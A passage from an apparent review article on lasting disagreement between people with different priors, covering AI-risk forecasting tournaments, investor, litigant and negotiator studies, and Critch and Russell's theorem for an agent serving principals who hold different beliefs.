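Each figure is a separate median, so the columns don't add up exactly. Both groups thought AI had a substantial chance of going very badly, but the concerned group placed that risk within a lifetime, while the sceptics spread it over centuries. The two groups gave similar chances that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 (90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group).

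The two groups disagreed about how long it would take to get from such an AI to one that runs the world. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. Sceptics thought some important tasks would still need people, robots would lag behind software, and society might build powerful AI without using it widely.

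The agreement on 30% and 40% is real but easy to overrate, because it depends on grouping extinction with less extreme outcomes. The median forecasts for AI intentionally causing extinction by 2100 were 12% and 0.02%, which differ by a factor of 600. The 30% and 40% forecasts also cover a thousand years, and nobody has a record of forecasting accurately over such a long period.

### Why they did not converge

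Differences in information can explain only part of the gap. The participants had read much of the same material, and ideal reasoners with a common prior would have reached agreement just by exchanging forecasts. These participants heard each other's forecasts for eight weeks and hardly changed their own, so either they had different priors or they gave little weight to the evidence behind the other side's forecasts. The crux about alignment researchers suggests the second explanation, as do the laboratory findings that people underuse evidence other people hold. But a sceptic who thinks a whole field reasons badly has a coherent reason for ignoring its opinions.

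Rosenberg and colleagues give more weight to the explanation that the two groups started from different assumptions. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the fact that many large mammals went extinct on most continents after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI would kill everyone or that humans would go on living safely beside something smarter than they are.

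One concerned participant noticed that this affected how people did the arithmetic. Sceptics listed the steps that would have to go wrong for humanity to go extinct, while concerned participants listed the steps that would have to go right for it to survive. If extinction needs five steps, each with a one in four chance given the steps before it, its probability is about 0.1%. If instead survival needs five steps, each with a 94% chance, the risk of extinction is about 27%. Neither list looks absurd, and the results are close to the two groups' original medians.

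The groups also disagreed about how much to trust arguments with many theoretical steps. This is a difference in models as well as priors, so more arguments of that kind are unlikely to resolve it.

The organisers chose participants because they disagreed, and the sceptics had already kept their forecasts below 1% through a tournament designed to persuade them. The two groups' failure to converge therefore shows that determined disagreement can survive eight weeks of good discussion, but not how often informed people in general would converge. Groups chosen for extreme answers also tend to give less extreme ones when asked again, so the concerned group's fall from 25% to 20% may overstate how much they learned.

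Incentives probably mattered less, since the organisers paid by the hour and nobody lost money by conceding a point. But participants may have cared about their standing among peers who shared their views, and Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how much such motives contributed. They think people would follow their peers mainly because a change of mind among reasoners they trust would suggest new evidence.

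Small changes in belief are common in science too. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had worked with their intellectual opponents, about 34% reported a change in belief, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated. Those scholars could often run a study to test their dispute, whereas the AI forecasters had to wait to see what happened.

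### How the short-run forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had answers. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| What AI achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
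|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a mathematics test | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The Olympiad result alone has a likelihood ratio of almost 4 in favour of the experts' view of AI progress. But across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Experts had also expected faster progress in climate technology than the superforecasters had, and there the experts were less accurate. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters predicted $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Many other questions were about slow trends or unlikely events, and on these, simply predicting no change was at least as accurate as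 a typical participant's forecast.

The correlations between individuals' accuracy and their forecasts of the various long-run risks were also all close to zero. The test included so few questions about AI that it could easily have missed a real connection.

Benchmark scores also can't show which camp is right, because we would expect fast progress if AI will soon be powerful, whether it turns out to be dangerous or stays under control. People can therefore come to agree about future test scores and still disagree about extinction. The superforecasters' errors are good evidence that they should expect AI to advance faster, but how much more they should fear it depends on what they think a powerful AI would do.

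More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and experts gave it 9%.

### The spread of opinion in 2026

The institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, which surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public repeatedly over three years. It measures how opinions differ and change, without asking participants to persuade each other. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half of the total variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. Reporting only the median expert's forecast leaves out both.

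The panel's ninth survey, from May and June 2026, asked about catastrophe under two scenarios for the year 2030. In the slow one, AI is a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. These are the median expert's chances that AI will kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026):

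| By | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

So a broad scenario for 2030 makes a fivefold difference to the estimated risk by 2100, although the narrower questions of 2023 seemed to settle very little. The scenario combines many developments that the earlier project asked about one at a time. The figures for 2100 are also close to the 2% and 12% that superforecasters and AI experts gave in 2022. That may be a coincidence, since the panel and the wording differ, but it fits the idea that the two groups had imagined different speeds of progress. Speed is unlikely to fully explain the 2023 gap, where the final medians differed by a factor of more than 160.

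Experts and superforecasters disagree much less about smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. The public's median was 35%. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union will restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2030.

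In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would frighten governments into acting before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity.

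## Field data on lasting disagreement and its costs

Unlike the AI forecasters, who lost nothing by keeping their opinions, investors, litigants and governments act on theirs and bear the consequences. Data on their actions can show the harm that disagreement does, but it's harder to tell what caused the disagreement. Researchers seldom have a record of what each side believed before a dispute began. A litigant who says she is sure to win may be trying to get a better offer. Even if she is sincere, her confidence could come from her prior or from a document that the other side hasn't seen.

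### Investors who stay optimistic

People answering a survey about the stock market have no opponent to bluff. In *Five Facts about Beliefs and Portfolios*, Giglio, Maggiori and colleagues (2021) studied such a survey by Vanguard, a large American investment firm. Every two months, Vanguard asked an almost random sample of its clients what return they expected from US shares. Giglio and colleagues matched 46,419 responses, from February 2017 to June 2020, to anonymized records of what those clients owned and traded. The average respondent had more than half a million dollars at Vanguard.

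They then measured how much of the variation in these answers came from fixed differences between people. If Ada expects 10% in every survey and Ben expects 2%, fixed differences account for all the variation. If both expect 10% in one survey and 2% in the next, changes over time account for all of it. Among 1,960 investors who answered at least five surveys, fixed differences accounted for 47.5% of the variation in expected one-year returns, and shifts in the average from survey to survey accounted for only 5%. The rest came from individual changes of mind and errors in answering. The period includes March 2020, when the pandemic crash lowered the average expectation by more than four percentage points.

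Among investors who answered at least eight times, fixed differences still accounted for 45.9% of the variation. Limiting the sample this way helps because a passing mood could look permanent when each person gives only a few answers. Giglio and colleagues found similar results in an older survey by the research organisation RAND, which questioned people up to 61 times between 2008 and 2016. In that survey, fixed differences accounted for 50–60% of the variation, and time for about 1%.

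Age, sex, wealth, region, confidence, past returns and frequency of logging in together explained only 6.8% of the lasting differences between investors in expected one-year returns, so it is hard to tell from these traits who the optimists are. Private information probably doesn't explain the differences, since few ordinary investors have any about the whole US market, and what they have should become public long before the differences fade. Different priors or models fit better, although the survey can't rule out that optimists and pessimists keep reading different news.

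These disagreements affect behaviour less than economists would expect. An investor who expects a return one percentage point higher holds only 0.7 percentage points more of her portfolio in shares, roughly a tenth of what a standard model predicts. The response is about three times as strong among confident, attentive investors who trade often and hold tax-advantaged accounts. Changes in belief hardly affect when people trade, but they help explain what people buy or sell when they do. Large differences in belief can therefore persist for years without producing much trade.

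### One election, opposite trades

*Belief Disagreement and Portfolio Choice* (Meeuwis, Parker and colleagues, 2022) used financial data on millions of households to study how they reacted to news they all received on the same night, Donald Trump's victory in the 2016 US presidential election. Households that were probably Republican moved money into shares and raised their portfolios' market beta, which measures how strongly a portfolio moves with the market, while those that were probably Democratic moved money into safe assets.

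Meeuwis and colleagues conclude that the two groups interpreted public information through different models of the world. If Ada thinks the winner's policies will raise profits and Ben thinks they will cause a recession, the election result is good news to her and bad news to him.

Investors can also trade for reasons that don't depend on such beliefs. A household might sell shares because the new government threatens the industry it works in, and it can no longer afford to risk its savings. Meeuwis and colleagues used detailed controls to rule out this kind of hedging, as well as differences in preferences and in exposure to the local economy. They still had to infer beliefs from trades, but people are less likely to posture when moving their own savings than when answering a pollster.

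Private information also does not easily explain the result, because the news that set off the trades was public. Under the no-trade theorem, investors would not have traded on the news alone if they had shared a prior, including about what the news would mean, and had already held the assets that suited them. A small share of the investors produced the overall effect, which fits Giglio and colleagues' finding that most people seldom act on their beliefs.

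### Experts and households on the same shock

In *Subjective Models of the Macroeconomy*, Andre, Pizzinelli and colleagues (2021) measured people's models more directly. They surveyed about 6,500 members of US households and 1,500 economic experts. In the main surveys, they told respondents the current unemployment and inflation rates and asked them to forecast both. They then described a sudden change, such as a half-point rise in the central bank's interest rate, and asked for new forecasts. The difference between a person's two forecasts shows what she thinks the change would do, regardless of how gloomy she is about the economy in general.

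A rise in interest rates could also tell people that the central bank has seen signs of trouble. To prevent this, Andre and colleagues said that the bank had not changed its assessment of the economy. Respondents still disagreed about the direction of the effects:

| Predicted effect of the rise in interest rates | Experts | Households |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rises | 72% | 51% |
| Unemployment does not change | 12% | 16% |
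| Unemployment falls | 15% | 33% |
| Inflation rises | 19% | 57% |
| Inflation falls | 72% | 30% |

Since everyone had the same information about the change, these differences come mostly from different models of how the economy responds. Households were more likely than experts to think firms would pass on their higher borrowing costs by raising prices. Experts were more likely to think people and firms would spend less, which lowers inflation. On average, households also expected a rise in income tax to increase inflation, while experts expected it to reduce inflation.

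Some of this disagreement depends on which mechanism comes to mind. Households forecast lower inflation when Andre and colleagues drew their attention to the effects of interest rates on demand. People who remembered the 1970s oil crisis thought more about rising costs when considering a jump in the oil price, and predicted larger increases in inflation and unemployment. A person's model may therefore be less fixed than a theorist would assume, although their experiences will keep bringing the same mechanisms to mind.

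People also gave different explanations of a real event, the recent surge in inflation. Andre, Haaland and colleagues (2026) asked more than 10,000 members of US households and 100 academic experts to explain it in their own words, and turned each explanation into a diagram of causes and effects. Households' explanations varied widely and were less detailed than the experts'. Households emphasized supply more than demand, and many blamed politics.

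### Workers and employers in court

Few researchers have recorded what both sides of a real dispute expected while a settlement was still possible. Sadka, Seira and Woodruff, in *Information and Bargaining through Agents* (2018, revised 2020), did this at the Mexico City Labor Court, where most cases involve dismissed workers claiming severance pay. They questioned the worker, or her lawyer if she was absent, and the employer's lawyer. One phase of the study covered cases at any stage, and the other covered cases at their first hearing. They also used records of past cases to predict each worker's chance of winning.

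| Average chance of winning | Cases at any stage | First hearings |
|---|---|---|
| Worker's side, by its own estimate | 79% | 80% |
| Employer's side, by its own estimate | 68% | 40% |
| Sum of the two estimates | 147% | 120% |
| Worker's side, predicted from past cases | 41% | 33% |

Private information could make the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning a case add up to more than 100%. Suppose that half of all workers have a useful document, half of all employers have a useful witness, and neither side knows what the other has. The worker's chance of winning is 90% if only she has evidence, 10% if only the employer does, and 50% if both or neither do. A worker with a document and an employer with a witness would then each estimate their own chance of winning at 70%. If they face each other, their estimates add up to 140%, even though they share a prior and neither has made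 a mistake.

But there are just as many cases in which neither side has evidence. Each side then gives itself 30%, and the sum is 60%. In the remaining cases the sum is 100%, so the overall average is 100%. The average is also 100% for any other private information, as long as the parties share a prior that matches how often each kind of case occurs. An average of 147% or 120% over hundreds of cases is therefore much better evidence against an accurate shared prior than one pair whose estimates sum to more than 100%.

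The test is limited because cases like the one with no evidence may settle early and drop out of the sample. Ideal reasoners would allow for this, because each would learn something from the other's failure to settle, but real litigants may not. The two sides could also mean different things by winning. An employer that expects to pay a small fraction of the claim might call that a win, and so might the worker.

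Bluffing seems a minor problem, because the parties were talking to researchers instead of to each other. Workers who came to the court for advice before filing a suit were even more confident and put their chances at 89%. Only 27% of the workers surveyed about ongoing cases knew that the law entitled them to 90 days' pay, and many were wrong about what they were suing for.

Sadka and colleagues then tested whether better information would help the parties settle. At randomly chosen hearings, they gave those present a one-page prediction for their case and spent about five minutes explaining it. In the phase that included cases at any stage, 6% of cases without the prediction settled that day, compared with about 11% of cases with it. At first hearings, the rates were 16% without the prediction and about 20% with it, a difference that could more easily be due to chance.

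The prediction raised settlement on the day by about 13 percentage points when the worker was there to receive it. When only her lawyer was there, it had almost no effect, even three and a half years later. Sadka and colleagues infer that lawyers did not pass the prediction on. A private lawyer typically charges about $100 to file a case and takes 30% of whatever the worker recovers, so he can profit from a case that is bad for his client. The worker's mistaken belief lasted partly because her lawyer had little reason to correct it.

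Few parties simply accepted the predicted sum. Among those who received a prediction, 29% of settlements were within a quarter of the predicted sum, compared with 24% among those who did not. In a further experiment, workers received a prediction before they had hired a lawyer or filed a suit. This raised the share who settled within two months by 6.4 percentage points, from a base of 39%.

Refusing to settle was expensive for many workers. Past cases that ended in a judgment took 2.4 years on average, and only 24% of those judgments led to any payment. After fees, workers lost money in about 40% of the cases filed by private lawyers. Two months after the further experiment, workers who had received a prediction were 7% less likely to say that they lacked food or couldn't pay for basic services.

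The experiment is strong evidence that giving people information can prevent costly disputes, because the researchers chose at random who received it. But it does not show that the remaining disagreement comes from different priors. Many workers lacked facts they could easily have been told, and overconfidence that comes from not knowing the law is easier to correct than a difference in priors.

Overconfidence may not always harm the person who has it. *Evidence, Beliefs, and the Design of Judicial Mechanisms*, by Galasso and Virag, models courts whose defendants misjudge their chances of conviction. In the model, a defendant's overconfidence makes plea offers less useful to the court but raises the defendant's own expected utility.

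### Malpractice suits and teachers' strikes

When nobody has surveyed the parties, researchers can try to infer their beliefs from the bargains they accept. In *Bargaining with Optimism* (which shares its main title with Yildiz's review), Merlo and Tang (2019) estimated both sides' beliefs in Florida medical malpractice suits from how often cases settled and for how much. Roughly, frequent trials suggest that the two sides' expectations were too far apart for a deal, and settlement amounts show what both were willing to accept.

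Rice University's *Do unrealistic expectations lead to unsettled malpractice lawsuits?* (2019) describes data on 6,405 malpractice cases from 1984 to 1999. When injuries were more severe, patients were more optimistic about winning and doctors were more pessimistic. These changes partly offset each other, and Merlo and Tang found that the two sides' joint optimism fell as severity rose. A patient's optimism doesn't prevent a settlement if the doctor also expects the patient to win.

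Both sides also seemed to make the same mistake about board certification, which means that a professional body has approved a doctor's training. Patients were more optimistic when the doctor was certified, and certified doctors were more pessimistic than others, but patients were actually less likely to win against certified doctors. A shared error like this need not cause a trial. If both sides put the patient's chance of winning at 60% when it is really 40%, they can settle easily, but the doctor will pay too much.

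Inferring beliefs from settlements avoids the problem of bluffing, but it depends on the bargaining model being right. Merlo and Tang's model attributes failed settlements to differences in belief about the verdict. If some patients went to trial because they had private evidence they couldn't prove in advance, the method would count that as optimism. So their estimates show how large the differences in belief would have to be if the model is correct, but they don't show that these differences caused the trials.

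Babcock, Wang and Loewenstein (1996), in *Choosing the Wrong Pond*, used a survey and negotiation data to study contract talks between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. Negotiators often argue that pay should match that of comparable districts, and each side can choose which districts to compare. In the survey, the districts that unions chose had higher salaries than those that boards chose, and strikes were more common where the difference was larger.

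This resembles the self-serving bias that Babcock and Loewenstein found in students who argued over the motorcycle accident. Private information is a weak explanation here, since salaries in neighbouring districts are hardly secret. But the lists are partly opinions about what is fair, rather than forecasts of how the talks will end. A union already prepared to strike also has a reason to pick well-paid neighbours, so the correlation doesn't prove that biased comparisons caused the strikes.

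### Paths to victory in war

Historians have no surveys of what leaders believed before a war, and governments' public statements are often threats, so historians have to infer those beliefs from other evidence. They can't conclude that two states had different priors just because both entered a war with a plan for winning it. Private information can also give both sides such plans. *Assurance and Self-Assurance under Power Imbalance* (Debs 2024) presents a model in which a strong state and a weak one share a prior, but each has private information about its own military capabilities and its resolve, meaning its willingness to bear the losses from fighting. The strong state hopes that its enemy will collapse in the first battle, while the weak state hopes to survive that battle and then see its enemy tire of the war. For example, the strong state may think there is a 70% chance that the weak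 one will collapse, while the weak one knows that it can hold out and thinks there is a 50% chance that the strong one will give up.

Debs applies this reasoning to the Pacific War between Japan and the United States, and opens with Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Russia had about five times Ukraine's material capabilities and expected a quick victory, while Ukraine's leaders trusted in their people's determination. Most Western analysts had also predicted that Russia would win quickly, so Vladimir Putin's mistake is weak evidence that he started from an unusual prior, although some observers took his confidence as a sign of irrationality.

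## A policy for one agent whose principals hold different models

Ada and Ben may disagree about their press for years, but someone still has to run it. If they hire one agent to act for both of them, they must agree on a policy that each will judge by their own beliefs. The standard method for designing such an agent comes from a theorem by Harsanyi, which assumes that the principals have the same beliefs.

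### Fixed weights

Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, gives a modern statement of the theorem. Suppose that the agent and all its principals rank uncertain prospects by expected utility, and that the agent is indifferent between two prospects whenever all the principals are. The value of a prospect to the agent must then be

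w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + … + c

Here V₁ and V₂ are the prospect's expected utilities for the first two principals, w₁ and w₂ are fixed weights, and c is a constant that doesn't affect the agent's choices. If the agent also prefers whatever all the principals prefer, the weights are positive. Principals who have the same beliefs and want a Pareto-optimal agent therefore only need to bargain over the weights. The agent then keeps those weights whatever it later observes.

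### A bet on the colour of a cake

*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) uses a small example to show how the recipe fails when beliefs differ. Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. They know each other's opinions, and they must choose the robot's policy before anyone sees the cake.

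If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it instead gives the whole cake to Alice when the cake is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both therefore prefer this policy, which amounts to a bet on the colour. If Bob shared Alice's belief, the bet would be worth 27 to her and only 3 to him, for a total of 30, compared with 40 from splitting.

A robot with fixed weights would never carry out this bet. Let r be Alice's weight and 1 − r Bob's. After seeing the cake, the robot scores giving everything to Alice at 30r, giving everything to Bob at 30(1 − r), and splitting at 20. It therefore gives Alice the cake if r is above 2/3, gives it to Bob if r is below 1/3, and splits it in between, whatever the colour. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3, two options tie, and the robot could use the colour to choose between them. Critch and Russell find that even then, one principal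 expects at most 20.

The bet is attractive only because the two disagree so strongly. If each were 60% sure of a different colour, the bet would be worth 0.6 × 30 = 18 to each, and both would prefer the 20 they get from splitting. Someone who assigns probability p to her colour values the bet at 30p, which is more than 20 only when p is above two thirds.

Weaker disagreements can still matter if the principals are not bargaining as equals. Suppose Alice is 60% sure the cake is red, Bob is 60% sure it is green, and Bob's bargaining position is so weak that he will accept a policy worth 12 to him. The robot could ignore the colour, splitting the cake with probability 60% and otherwise giving it all to Alice. Bob then expects 12 and Alice expects 24. If the robot instead gives Alice the whole cake when it is red and splits it when it is green, Bob still expects 12, but Alice expects 26.

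### One decision problem made from two

To find the general rule, Critch and Russell describe each principal's view as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. This is a decision problem in which the agent cannot see the state of the world directly. It consists of:

- the possible states, and the probability of each at the start
- the actions the agent can take
- the probability that each action in each state leads to each next state
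- the probability of each observation in each state
- a utility for every sequence of states
- the number of steps.

Alice's and Bob's POMDPs must have the same actions, observations and number of steps, so that one policy can work in both. Everything else can differ. In the paper jam example, Ada's states could describe only the weather and Ben's only the paper.

The agent may choose its policy at random at the start. If one policy gives Alice and Bob expected utilities of (30, 0) and another gives them (20, 20), a fair coin toss between the two gives (25, 10). The achievable pairs therefore form a convex shape. A Pareto-optimal policy lies on its upper right edge, where a straight line can touch the shape without cutting into it. The slope of that line gives a pair of weights for which the policy maximises

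w₁ × Alice's expected utility + w₂ × Bob's expected utility

Each expectation here is based on that principal's own beliefs before the robot has seen anything. With equal weights, the cake bet scores 27 and the split scores 20, so fixed weights give the right policy at this stage. It is a mistake to apply the same weights again after the robot has seen the cake.

Critch and Russell avoid it by combining the two POMDPs into one. Imagine that a hidden coin, which lands on Alice's side with probability w₁, decides at the start which principal's POMDP is real. If it lands on her side, the world works as she believes and her utility is the one that counts. Otherwise, the world works as Bob believes and his utility counts. The expected utility of any policy in this mixture is exactly the weighted sum above, so the agent only has to solve one ordinary decision problem. As it makes observations,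 it updates its probability for how the coin landed. By Bayes' rule, its odds on Alice's side are

(w₁ / w₂) × P₁(observations) / P₂(observations)

where P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities that Alice's and Bob's models gave to everything the agent has observed, given the actions it took. At each step, the agent should therefore choose the action that maximises

w₁ × P₁(observations) × E₁(U₁) + w₂ × P₂(observations) × E₂(U₂)

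E₁(U₁) is the utility that Alice would expect from the action if she knew what the agent has observed, and E₂(U₂) is the corresponding quantity for Bob. So the agent judges each principal's interest by that principal's own model and multiplies the principal's weight by the probability that model gave to the agent's observations. If the principals share all their beliefs, P₁ and P₂ are always equal and the relative weights never change, which gives Harsanyi's rule. The theorem extends to more than two principals.

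For the cake, with equal weights at the start, the rule gives these results:

| Each principal's confidence in their colour | Value of the bet to each | Weight of the one who was right | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 27 | 90% | Gives that person the cake |
| 67% | 20 | 67% | Either |
| 60% | 18 | 60% | Splits the cake |

The proof needs a small correction. Suppose Alice's weight is 1, Bob's is 0, and there is a second cake that Alice doesn't want. Throwing it away scores the same as giving it to Bob, so a robot that maximises the weighted sum may throw it away. This policy is only weakly Pareto-optimal, meaning no other policy would make both principals better off. It isn't Pareto-optimal in the usual sense, because the robot could help Bob without making Alice worse off. Critch and Russell use the usual definition but allow zero weights. In finite problems like theirs,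 requiring both weights to be positive fixes this.

### Principals who want the same thing

If the principals disagree only about how the world works, U₁ and U₂ are the same, and the hidden coin determines only whose beliefs are right. The theorem then implies that the agent acts like an ordinary Bayesian whose prior is the weighted average of its principals' priors.

Suppose Ada and Ben both want the press to run well, but she puts the chance of a fault at 20% and he puts it at 80%. If their mechanic gives them equal weight, he should start with a 50% chance of a fault. When the amber lamp comes on, which both think is four times as likely with a faulty press, he raises that to 80%. The theorem gives the same answer by updating Ada's and Ben's beliefs separately. Ada had put the chance of the lamp lighting at 32% and Ben at 68%, so these become their weights. Their new probabilities of a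 fault are 50% and 94%, and the weighted average is 80%.

But the weights change only when one owner's model predicts the agent's observations better than the other's. When both owners start at 50% but read the lamp in opposite ways, their models give every record of the lamp the same probability, so the weights stay equal. Their opposite conclusions then average to 50%, and the mechanic learns nothing from the lamp. If the lamp lights once on a machine that both know to be broken, as Ada expects and Ben doesn't, her weight rises to 80%.

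The hidden coin is stranger when principals want different things, because it ties how the world works to whose wishes matter. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017), which gives an earlier version of the theorem, suggests that people may be doing something similar when they feel they have answered a moral question by observing the world. They might be acting on a mixture of outlooks, each with its own beliefs and values, and shifting towards the one that predicts best.

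### A robot on a frozen lake

Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, built a small agent of this kind. It moves around a grid called FrozenLake, one square at a time. The first principal wants it to reach goal 1 and is certain that every move succeeds. The second wants it to reach goal 2 and thinks each move has a 20% chance of sending it to the wrong neighbouring square because the ice is slippery.

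In the first run, no move slipped. The agent set off towards goal 2, but turned towards goal 1 after eight moves without a slip. The first principal's model gave eight such moves a probability of 1, and the second's gave them 0.8⁸, or about 17%. This shifted the odds towards the first principal by a factor of about six, which is enough to raise a weight of 25% to about 67%.

In the second run, the ice was slippery and the agent slipped on its first move. The first principal had considered a slip impossible, so their weight fell to zero and the agent headed for goal 2. If the first principal had allowed a 1% chance of a slip, one slip would have divided the odds by 20, and about 14 moves without a slip would have restored them. A principal who is certain of a model can therefore permanently lose all influence over the agent in a single step.

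At each point, Desai and colleagues also simulated the rest of the journey 100 times in the world as the losing principal imagined it, to calculate how much that principal would still expect to gain. In the first run, the second principal's expectations held up until the agent turned, then fell sharply. In the second run, the first principal could see immediately that the agent would never reach goal 1. Desai and colleagues warn that a principal in this position may be tempted to end the cooperation.

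The experiment confirms that a program can apply the theorem, but not that people would accept the results. The agent could always see where it was, so the test left out the hidden states that make a POMDP hard. One referee also objected to the name "reinforcement learning" in the reviews NIPS (2018) published with the paper. The term normally means learning from rewards by trial and error, but this agent had both models from the start and only had to plan.

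### How much the loser loses

Over time, small differences in prediction can shift nearly all the weight to one principal. Suppose Ada thinks a lamp lights on 80% of starts, Ben thinks it lights on 70%, and Ada is right. If they begin with equal weights, Ada's weight will typically reach 99% after about 180 starts. Ben would then have almost no say in anything the agent does, even in matters unrelated to the lamp.

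Economists had found the same pattern in markets. In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, Blume and Easley (2006) showed that when goods are divided in a Pareto-optimal way among equally patient consumers, those with less accurate beliefs eventually consume almost nothing. QuantEcon's online lecture *Heterogeneous Beliefs and Financial Markets* works through a two-person case in which each person's share equals a weight that changes exactly as in Critch and Russell's theorem. A person with a wrong model can still end up with almost everything if the other person's model is further from the truth. In one simulation, the truth was an even mixture of the two people's models, and the person whose model was closer to it held 92% of the goods on average after 100 periods. If both models are equally far from the truth, the shares swing forever between almost nothing and almost everything.

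*TASRA* (2023), a survey of large-scale risks from AI, concludes that a deal may be unable both to look good to Alice and Bob at the start and to treat them equitably over time, and that only removing their differences in belief removes this trade-off. Some principals may prefer equity. Another of the NIPS referees thought that people often choose a fair deal over a Pareto-optimal one that favours somebody else. People also disagree about whether a gain that rests on opposite beliefs is an improvement at all.

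Differences in patience can shift the weights even when beliefs are the same. Pitis gives the example of an agent that balances play, worth 0.5 a day, against work, worth 0.3 a day. Each further day of delay cuts the value of play by half but the value of work by only a tenth. Always playing is worth 1.00 in total, always working is worth 3.00, and playing for one day and then working forever is worth 3.20. So the agent plays today and plans to start work tomorrow. If it applies the same weights afresh each day, it keeps putting off work and ends up always playing, the worst of these plans. To keep to its plan, it must reduce the weight on play relative to work as time passes. Harsanyi's fixed weights therefore require a shared attitude to time as well as shared beliefs.

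### What the principals must know about each other

Critch and Russell assume that the principals have common knowledge of each other's priors and have finished learning from each other. Suppose Bob is 90% sure of a green cake because he has phoned the baker. Alice would adopt his opinion and refuse the bet if she knew about the call, but if she doesn't know, she accepts a bet that she will probably lose. The theorem is meant for the disagreement that remains after the principals have shared such information, and principals with a common prior would have none left.

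Critch suggests that principals could trade information for influence. Alice might accept a lower weight in return for hearing what the baker said, because a better-informed policy could still leave her better off. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, a 2020 research agenda, proposes that people who fear upsetting each other by revealing that they disagree could share information privately with the AI system. But the principals would then no longer know each other's priors, so the theorem as it stands would not cover this case.

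Pitis objects that the bargain is socially suboptimal when the agent knows more than either principal, and recommends working to unify the principals' probabilities instead. Suppose Ada thinks that restarting a jammed press clears the jam, but the mechanic knows that it burns out the motor. Under the theorem, he must still judge Ada's interest by her model. If her weight is high enough, he will restart the press and ruin it, even though she would presumably rather he told her about the motor.

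### Why a principal might lie

The agent must also learn what each principal believes. The NIPS referees doubted that people could state their beliefs precisely enough, or would want to. One thought the theorem at least removes the temptation to cheat, since a principal gains weight by supplying a model that predicts well. Over a long series of observations, a principal should expect an honest report to get the most weight, but the cake example shows that a principal can gain by lying when there is only one observation.

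Suppose Alice is 90% sure of red but tells the robot she is only 50% sure, while Bob reports his beliefs honestly. If the cake is red, Alice's odds are 50 to 10, so her weight is 83% and she still gets the whole cake. If it is green, her odds are 50 to 90, so Bob's weight is only 64%. He needs two thirds to get the whole cake, so the robot splits it. By her true beliefs, Alice now expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29, up from 27 if she reports honestly. Bob expects 18, less than the 20 he would get if they always split the cake.

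Later work on honesty has dealt mainly with preferences. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, studied a robot that watches several people choose for themselves and then acts to maximise the sum of their payoffs. A person may choose misleadingly to influence the robot, but then gets a worse result from their own choice. In a second paper with the same main title, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) showed that people work in a way that reveals their true preferences if their own efforts earn a large enough part of the total reward. This might extend to beliefs, because somebody who acts on a false model also gets worse results. However, choices depend on both beliefs and preferences, so the robot would have to work out which of the two explains each choice.

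Critch and Russell also assume that only the agent acts after the deal, though they acknowledge that principals usually still live in the agent's environment. The assumption matters because the agent's observations determine who gains influence. In the 2018 version of the cake example, Alice and Bob disagree about whether the robot's sensors will show a red or a green tint, so Bob could gain influence by putting a green bulb in the kitchen.

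### Choosing the weights

Pareto-optimality rules out wasteful policies, but the principals still have to bargain over which of the remaining policies to adopt. As Critch points out, a policy that serves only Alice can be Pareto-optimal, and Bob would refuse it if he could do better on his own.

*Risk Sharing Among Many* (Ogaku, 2025) analyses a procedure that leads to an efficient choice without a common prior or an outside authority. In the main example, farmers pool their hurricane losses but disagree about the risks. One party posts a price for every possible way of sharing the losses, and the prices must average zero. With two parties, the other then chooses an option and pays its price.

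The cake shows how this works, if Alice and Bob measure utility in dollars and choose among four policies before seeing the cake. Alice sets each price at Bob's value for the policy minus his average value, which is $19.25:

| Policy | Value to Alice | Value to Bob | Price Bob pays Alice | Alice's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on the colour | $27 | $27 | $7.75 | $34.75 |
| Split the cake | $20 | $20 | $0.75 | $20.75 |
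| All to Alice | $30 | $0 | −$19.25 | $10.75 |
| All to Bob | $0 | $30 | $10.75 | $10.75 |

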